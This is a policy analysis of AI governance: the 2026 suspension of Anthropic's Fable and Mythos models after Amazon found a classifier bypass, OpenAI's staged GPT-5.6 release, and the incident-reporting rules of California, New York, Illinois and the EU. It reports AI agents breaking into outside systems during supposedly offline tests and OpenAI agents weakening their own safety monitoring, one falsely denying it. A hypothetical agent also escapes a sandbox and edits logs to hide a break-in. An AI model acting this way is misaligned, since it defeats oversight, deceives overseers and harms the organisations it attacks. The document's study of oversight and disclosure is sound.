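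Kessler's answer is hard to reconcile with Transformer's report that CAISI was peripheral, although CAISI could have supplied an evaluation that senior officials barely used. Publishing the evaluation would settle the matter. In June, four House members from both parties had asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) what technical evaluations the order was based on, who had prepared them, whether other available models had the same abilities, and what would persuade the department to lift the restriction. In S&P Global's account of the hearing, Kessler provided none of this information.

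### How serious was the weakness?

Anthropic based its defence on marginal risk, arguing that the bypass gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. On the day of the order, it said that publicly available models could find the same flaws. It later reported that several less capable models had done so in its tests, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one piece of demonstration code.

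Anthropic had an interest in these results, but independent experts took a similar view. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Its organiser, Alex Stamos, argued in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Fable could demonstrate individual flaws, which defenders also need to do, but only the Mythos models could turn those demonstrations into fully automated attacks. On his account, taking the models away would therefore hurt defenders more than attackers.

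Officials were concerned about the abilities that the safeguards blocked. One told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. If Amazon's researchers could get past the classifiers within days of the launch, somebody else might get further. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the think tank CNAS, reports that Anthropic's own documentation for Fable recorded that the UK's AISI had found a way around the safeguards within hours of testing. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but it expected that someone eventually would.

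The two sides also disagreed about Anthropic's conduct. Sacks said that Amodei had dismissed the weakness and refused to fix it. Officials told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the company had failed to honour an executive order of 2 June on cooperation over new models. A source close to Anthropic denied any refusal, and the company said that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. If the government had approved it, officials needed new information to justify changing their minds three days later. Amazon's report was new, but its importance depended on whether the bypass unlocked abilities that other models lacked.

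### What ended the suspension

Anthropic's senior technical staff arrived in Washington that weekend. According to the official who spoke to Axios, they wanted to show that they had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged the changes inadequate and Anthropic had to make more. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that he had found appropriate safeguards in place. Fable stayed offline until Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored it the next day.

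By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Anthropic reported that it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also interrupted more harmless programming work. The 99% figure applies only to that technique. The reversal was therefore most likely based on a judgement by CAISI and the NSA that the later fixes were good enough.

Lutnick gave somewhat different reasons. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, reports that in his final letter he relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, but set no criteria for doing so and offered no right of appeal. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles had pressed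 the department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. The improved safeguards may have been necessary for the reversal but not the only reason for it.

Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the shutdown. They could still have had reason to reject the first fixes, since strong safeguards can have a flaw that needs fixing. But this account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic, and Transformer reports that the administration that same month stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

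### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to the government for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the release. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 government-approved companies. OpenAI had concluded that the model fell below the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026).

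CAISI then did more testing, while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talking to the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports.

This was closer to a risk-informed decision. Officials intervened before the broad release, and some customers could use the model in the meantime. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that officials supported a wider release unless the additional testing raised concerns. A bad result from the government's testers could therefore have changed the outcome, though the government did not say publicly how bad it would have to be.

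It is unclear how voluntary the delay was. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models (*Scoop*, 2026). But OpenAI agreed to the delay two weeks after the government forced a competitor's models offline, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, called the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

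### Two readings

A supporter of the Anthropic order can say that officials responded quickly to a real danger and relented once the safeguards improved. Anthropic had described Mythos-class hacking skills as too dangerous for general release. The warning came from a company with billions of dollars invested in Anthropic's success, and officials asked for a voluntary withdrawal before they used the law. They had good reason not to accept Anthropic's assurances, since it had the most to lose. A false alarm would not prove them wrong, because delaying a flagged model can be the better choice even when most flags are false.

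The opposing view is that officials made the decision first and gathered most of the evidence afterwards. They had threatened export controls, and the NSA had reportedly asked for them, before Amazon's researchers found anything. The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act, too little time for a serious comparison with other models. The best-documented technical work took place during the negotiations, when Anthropic already had to satisfy the government to have the suspension lifted. Officials also said little about the harm to organisations using Mythos 5 to repair their software.

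The public record supports the second view of how the suspension began and, with less certainty, the first view of how it ended. Evidence of a weakness was enough to shut the models down, and Anthropic's evidence on the first day that the weakness was minor did not stop the shutdown. A brief suspension while CAISI checked whether the bypass gave users any new ability would have been much easier to defend. If CAISI had found none, Fable could have returned within days and the fix could have come later. The government may have had classified evidence, particularly about Chinese access to Mythos, that justified a longer suspension. The House members offered to hear such evidence in a classified session.

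CNAS proposed that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process for handling future cases. They would reproduce each reported bypass, try it on other companies' models and rate its severity by how many kinds of request it unlocks, how dangerous the results are and how easily other people could repeat it. The response would depend on the rating and could range from a simple repair to a complete shutdown. Anthropic began drafting a similar scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Under either scheme, a developer given a day's warning would at least know which tests to run.

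## What developers must disclose, to whom and when

The US government learned of the weakness in Fable 5 because Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about it. Legislators write disclosure laws so that officials depend less on such warnings. California, New York, Illinois and the EU now have these laws for frontier models. The laws differ in what a developer must disclose, to whom and when. These three questions are the best way to define transparency.

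Developers may disclose information to the public, a regulator, an auditor or an outside tester, and they may do so before training, before staff start using the model, before release or after something has gone wrong. A long report published on release day is useful to customers, but it comes too late for an official who wanted to know about the previous six months of internal use.

### Publishing, reporting, lending the model and speaking out

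Suppose a developer discovers that its unreleased model can write working attack software. It could publish a summary of the result without letting anyone else test the model. It could send the details in confidence to a state office, which would inform officials but not the public. It could give the UK's AISI access to the model, and AISI's testers would find the ability themselves without a written report from the company. If the developer did none of these, the engineer who ran the test could take the result to the attorney general under a law that forbids the company from punishing her.

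Anyone can criticise a published document, but it contains only what the company is willing to show its rivals. A confidential report can include more, though the public has to trust the office that reads it. Testers with access to the model don't have to rely on the developer's description, but they need skill and equipment. Whistleblower protection matters most when a company is hiding something, and it works only if an employee is willing to speak up.

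The three state laws rely on published documents and confidential reports, and two of them also protect employees. None of the three gives officials a right to test a model, whereas the EU's law does.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would take almost four months to do that many. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run that it intends to exceed that threshold. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

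Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds the company uses, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. The law lets the company set its own thresholds and rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

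Developers must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model by the day they release it. Small developers need only give basic facts such as intended uses and supported languages. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Most leading companies were already publishing similar reports, but the legislature found that not all did so consistently or in enough detail.

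Companies worry that such documents will reveal trade secrets. SB 53 lets them redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. This largely resolves the concern about rivals but serves readers less well, because the company decides what to remove and the law gives no official routine access to the full text.

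Before a model is released, officials get information mainly from a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use. Large developers send this summary in confidence to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose themselves.

The law also requires every frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

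- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person is hurt or dies as a result;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or dies as a result;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and not as part of a test designed to provoke this.

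A risk counts as "catastrophic" only if it is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

The definition contains a version of marginal risk. It excludes dangers from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. This exclusion could cover information found in a textbook, but not information available only from a competitor's chatbot. Anthropic's defence of Fable in June, that rival models could find the same flaws, would not meet this condition.

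A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

A detailed account of how a model escaped its controls could help someone do it again, so California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. Officials must weigh security risks before forwarding an incident report to other parts of government. From January 2027, the office will publish a yearly report with anonymised totals. These rules protect the details well, but they also keep them from other developers whose systems may have the same weakness, unless officials find another way to warn them.

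The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident breaks the law without facing this fine. This is a strong answer to the fear that disclosure rules will overload start-ups with paperwork, but it may go too far, because a company with billions of dollars from investors and no sales yet would count as small, however capable its model. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future, and it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year.

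Opinions on the law as a whole depend on what people expect disclosure to achieve. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored it against ten governance principles, such as safety and accountability, and found that it matched them only partially or vaguely. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* presents it as a first step that gathers evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development.

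### New York's RAISE Act

The bill that New York legislators first passed, in June 2025, would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. In Casper and colleagues' terms, New York gave up a substantive rule and kept the process rules. Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

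The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of California's law, including the 10²⁶ and $500 million thresholds and the four kinds of incident. It applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

The largest difference is speed. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did, so a company can't delay the deadline with a long internal investigation. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, a word that leaves more room for argument.

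New York also creates a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services and charges large developers for the office's costs. A large developer must file a statement with the office before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contact people, but contains no information about the model's dangers. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, and it can fine a company $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or false. Illinois will require a similar statement.

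New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. The New York office can also write new rules without new legislation, such as requiring more information after an incident or asking developers to send it their frameworks. Officials can therefore ask for better reports if the first ones are uninformative. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million in both states, but New York's rises to $3 million for later violations.

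### Illinois and its auditors

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 1 January 2027, companies must file statements and whistleblowers are protected, and the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The incident-reporting clause sets no later date, so it should also apply from the start of 2027. It gives developers 72 hours, the same deadline as New York's, to report an incident to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

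The annual audit required by the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is new in American law. Each large developer must hire an outside firm to check whether it has met the Act's requirements on frameworks, published reports and truthful statements. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier safety. It gets to see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer may forbid copying and require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises.

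The auditor then writes a signed report on any material failures, the developer's internal controls and the audit's methods. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials who ask for the report are legally entitled only to a version with permitted redactions. The private auditor will therefore know more about the developer's compliance than the government that ordered the audit.

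The auditor checks compliance rather than testing the model, so a developer could pass by following a weak framework perfectly. But someone outside the company will at least have compared its published statements with its internal records, which no outsider does under the California and New York laws. DLA Piper (2026) notes that Virginia has told its officials to study whether independent verification is feasible. A draft bill in Congress would have federal officials license the auditors.

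The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which suggests that these two large developers consider the burden manageable. Smaller developers don't have to buy an audit.

Developers could still have to prepare separate paperwork for each of the three state laws. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, criticizes the RAISE Act for adding "another unique state standard". The laws' texts give this criticism limited support. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. This is nearly right, but New York requires more detail. Davis Wright Tremaine calls all three laws "substantially harmonized" and thinks they amount to a national standard in practice.

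The three laws contain no obvious conflict in which one state requires what another forbids. A developer can meet nearly all their demands, apart from separate filings and fees, by writing one framework in the detail New York requires, reporting every incident within 72 hours and paying for the Illinois audit. Each state can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, if one is adopted. The objection will become stronger if New York's office uses its power to add requirements or if more states pass laws that do not copy California's wording.

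### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, though the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Every company that offers such a model in the EU must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers who publish their weights under a free licence are exempt from some of these duties.

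Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", regardless of the developer's revenue. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can designate other models. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

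The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will do so. Companies plan their computing power before a large training run, so the AI Office can know about a model well before its release. None of the state laws requires such a notice.

The Act leaves much of the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers may sign it to show that they comply with the Act, or show this by other means. Those that sign the safety chapter agree to give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk, normally by the time the model reaches the EU market. They publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risk. Most of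 the information therefore goes to a regulator, whereas the American laws require developers to publish more of it online.

The Code also defines "without undue delay" through deadlines that depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The first report can be brief, because the developer sends updates and a final report later.

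The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine a developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million.

The AI Omnibus, the EU's recent package of amendments, did not change this date. It postponed the separate rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai). Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 still have until August 2027 to make them comply.

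The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes a clear change from the previous year's cooperative approach. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their heavier duties.

The office also asked about the summer's incidents, in which an OpenAI agent hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three other organisations. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk's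 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). By 6 December it was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal investigations could open within the month.

### Employees who speak out

All these laws leave it to the developer to notice an incident and decide whether it must be reported. An employee who thinks the company decided wrongly may be the only other person who knows about the incident.

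California protects "covered" employees, those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also can't use a contract to silence them. Employees are protected even if they are mistaken, as long as their belief was reasonable. These protections don't cover disclosures to journalists, and employees in other roles would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

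Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the person who made a report every month, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in a report. In court, the employee need only show that speaking out probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This rule matters because employers can nearly always find another reason to dismiss someone.

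Illinois copied most of these protections but left out the rule on proof. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on general employment law. The EU's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, including contractors and former staff, and the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for them. An engineer in San Francisco could use the channel, but the directive probably would not protect her job.

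### The four laws side by side

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 2028 | August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | All general-purpose models; heavier duties presumed over 10²⁵ |
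| Who has the fullest duties | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Any developer of a model with systemic risk |
| Public documents | Framework, transparency reports | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same, plus redacted audit report | Training-data summary; some safety summaries |
| Confidential documents | Internal-use risk summaries | Internal-use risk summaries | Internal-use risk summaries | Technical documentation; framework and model reports |
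| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Own whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes | Through the EU directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
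| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; new state office | Attorney general; emergency agency | European Commission, through the AI Office |

### One break-in under four laws

A hypothetical developer in San Francisco has revenue of $2 billion and sells its current model in all three states and the EU. In late February 2027 its staff are testing an agent built on the unreleased next version. The agent is supposed to practise attacks inside a simulated network, but it finds a route to the real internet, breaks into the server of a freight company in Rotterdam and copies 40,000 customer records. An engineer discovers this at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March. Nobody has been hurt, and the repairs will cost the freight company about $300,000.

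The developer probably owes no incident report to any of the three states. Nobody stole its weights or was injured. The agent did carry out a cyberattack without human oversight, which is one of the things that can make a risk catastrophic, but the damage would have to be more than 3,000 times greater to qualify. The California Legislature's definition of catastrophic risk, which the other two states adopted, was evidently meant for disasters. It excludes the kind of near miss that officials could learn from with the least harm.

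The answer may change if the agent also edited its activity logs to hide the break-in from the company's monitors. Deceiving the developer to escape monitoring is a listed incident. The exception for tests wouldn't apply, because staff designed the exercise to draw out hacking skill, not deception. But the deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgement first. A cautious company would report it. If the engineer found the edited logs that same morning, reports would be due to the New York office and the two Illinois authorities by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, and to California by Tuesday 16 March.

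If the victim is instead a hospital and the break-in endangers patients, but staff restore the systems before anyone is hurt, the 24-hour rule may not apply. All three states apply the rule only to a "critical safety incident" that threatens life, and an event without an injury or any deception may not fit any of the four categories of critical safety incident.

In the EU, the Act may not apply at all. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The developer could argue that its agent was an unreleased research system. The Commission could reply that the test became a real-world one when the agent reached Rotterdam, or that the new version belongs to a model already on sale. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the real agent hacks. *OpenAI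 Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a company that filed without waiting for an answer.

If the Act does apply, the theft of personal data could count as a serious incident because it may breach EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A company that had signed the Code would be wise to treat the theft as a serious cybersecurity breach and report it to the AI Office by Saturday 6 March.

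The public might never learn of the break-in from these filings. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California and New York would publish anonymised totals in January 2028, and Illinois would do so by January 2029. The AI Office must protect confidential business information. None of the four laws requires the developer to warn the freight company. Once the freight company knows, EU data protection law will usually require it to inform its regulator within 72 hours, and its customers too if the risk to them is high.

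So far the public has relied on companies to publish voluntarily. 高 reports that after the Hugging Face hack, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. If the developer in the example stayed silent, the engineer could still go to California's attorney general, but only if handling such risks was part of her job. She would also have to show that she reasonably believed the company had broken the law or was creating a catastrophic danger, which could be hard for an unreported $300,000 break-in.

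## Whether disclosure tells governments what they need to know

A hypothetical break-in like the one in Rotterdam might fall outside all four disclosure laws. Even when a law applies, disclosure makes AI safer only if the developer knows the relevant facts about its model and reports them fully and on time, a recipient can interpret the report, and someone acts on it. Each of these conditions can fail separately and needs its own remedy. For example, a fine for lying doesn't help when the developer never noticed the fact it should have reported.

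### What developers know about their own models

Developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, but in 2026 they also discovered important things that they had missed. Anthropic publishes a risk report every few months. The August edition disclosed a gap in the company's classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary. Anthropic then raised its earlier estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who had relied on the earlier estimate had been given too favourable a picture, although the company apparently believed it.

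Anthropic also took about seven months to find one of its models' break-ins. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test that was meant to have no internet access. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three other break-ins, but the search missed a set of tests that had also been online. Staff found those tests in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The company might not have found the January break-in if it hadn't been preparing for an outside review.

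Developers can't always explain the incidents they disclose. On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Officials therefore can't learn from OpenAI whether it will happen again.

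Developers therefore know most about facts they can look up, such as which staff use an unreleased model. They know less about behaviour that appears only rarely across millions of transcripts, and least about what causes it.

### What safety frameworks commit companies to

A safety framework should let outsiders predict what a developer will do when a model becomes dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) tests how far the frameworks of twelve companies do this. It scores each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and gives a supporting passage and a suggested improvement for each score.

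Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion would have scored 54%.

| Part of the framework | What it covers | Median score | Score from copying the best of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting an acceptable level of risk and measuring against it | 17% | 39% |
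| Risk treatment | Choosing safeguards and checking that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |

Companies could improve most easily on governance, because good written examples of most practices already exist for them to copy. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Risk analysis is harder to improve this way because even the best examples are poor.

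All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the greatest likelihood and severity of harm that a company will accept. A clear tolerance might be at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that a model helps cause an attack killing 1,000 people. Instead, the companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without tying them to measurable conditions.

Developers can fairly reply that nobody knows how to estimate such a small probability for a new model. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. But they would also have given credit for measurable conditions that weren't numerical, and most companies lacked those. A company that doesn't state its risk tolerance still has one, implied by its choice of safeguards, and outsiders cannot easily see if that tolerance loosens.

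The percentages reflect the weights that Stelling and colleagues chose, and they measure whether a commitment appears in a document. A company may do more or less than it has written down, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't measure how safe the company is.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines whether each provision in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework demands, requests, encourages or merely allows an action. The method comes from research on how designed objects shape behaviour. For example, a locked turnstile demands a ticket, while a sign only requests one.

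One analysis of OpenAI's safety framework found that it requests, but does not require, evaluations in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The analysis compared these areas with an MIT catalogue of 24 categories of AI risk and found that the framework gave low priority to 21 of them. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the company's Safety Advisory Group and provides the resources for its work. He can also reject its recommendations or decide without it. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

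Some of this criticism is too harsh. Coggins and colleagues say the framework cannot demand anything partly because it is only a PDF file, which is true of any corporate policy. They also say that OpenAI "encourages" the release of models with a "medium" ability to enable severe harm. Their evidence is that OpenAI dropped the labels "low" and "medium", which it said had played no operational role. The focus on a few catastrophic dangers is also defensible in a document of this kind. The chief executive's discretion is a more serious problem for governments, because an official who has read the whole framework still can't predict what OpenAI will do.

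California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so the commitments in these frameworks have some legal force. However, Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

The companies have also changed their rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a required review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, backed by evidence. These measures come closer to what Coggins and colleagues would call demands, though OpenAI still writes the rules and judges whether it has met them.

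*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who says that the third version of Anthropic's framework dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objects that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's first place in the 2025 ranking is therefore a poor guide to what the company promises now.

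The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators of what they reveal about their models and business practices. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues gave 13 companies an average of 41 points, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed the least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models and what effects that use has.

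Part of the fall may come from the researchers' revisions to the indicators since 2024. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list, but IBM doesn't compete to build the most capable models and so has fewer secrets to protect. The index is also a poor measure of danger, since a company could describe a reckless project in full and score well.

### Anthropic's claim that the risk was low

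A risk report makes a claim about actual models, so an outsider with access to the evidence can check it. In its August risk report, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. One danger was that a model with access to an organisation's systems might tamper with them or with the organisation's decisions. The company rated this risk "low" for the models it had on 15 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), it had rated the risk "very low" in February and raised the rating because of the recent break-ins.

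Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the case on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder or known kinds of misalignment. Anthropic thought its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if severe misalignment had gone unnoticed, so the case depends heavily on the company's ability to detect it.

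Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained examples withheld from the public. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented and kept all its conclusions.

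Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in the safeguards and in the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

These two judgements are consistent, because a model that isn't capable of causing a catastrophe poses a low risk even if nobody can show that its aims are good. But this reason for calling the risk low weakens as models improve, whereas good monitoring could keep protecting people for longer. In August, Anthropic's staff were already heavily using an unreleased model, "Model 2", which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. A government that read only the word "low" would not learn that the reason for it might soon no longer hold.

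The withheld examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could reach the right conclusion about July's models and still overestimate how well the company would catch a dangerous successor. That error would matter to an official deciding whether to let the company rely on monitoring.

METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, when it reviewed the part of the February report on AI automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had surveyed staff about what its model could do. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the counting of one missing answer as a "no". It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence that had appeared since the report, including its own tests. It said it would probably have disagreed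 on the report's evidence alone.

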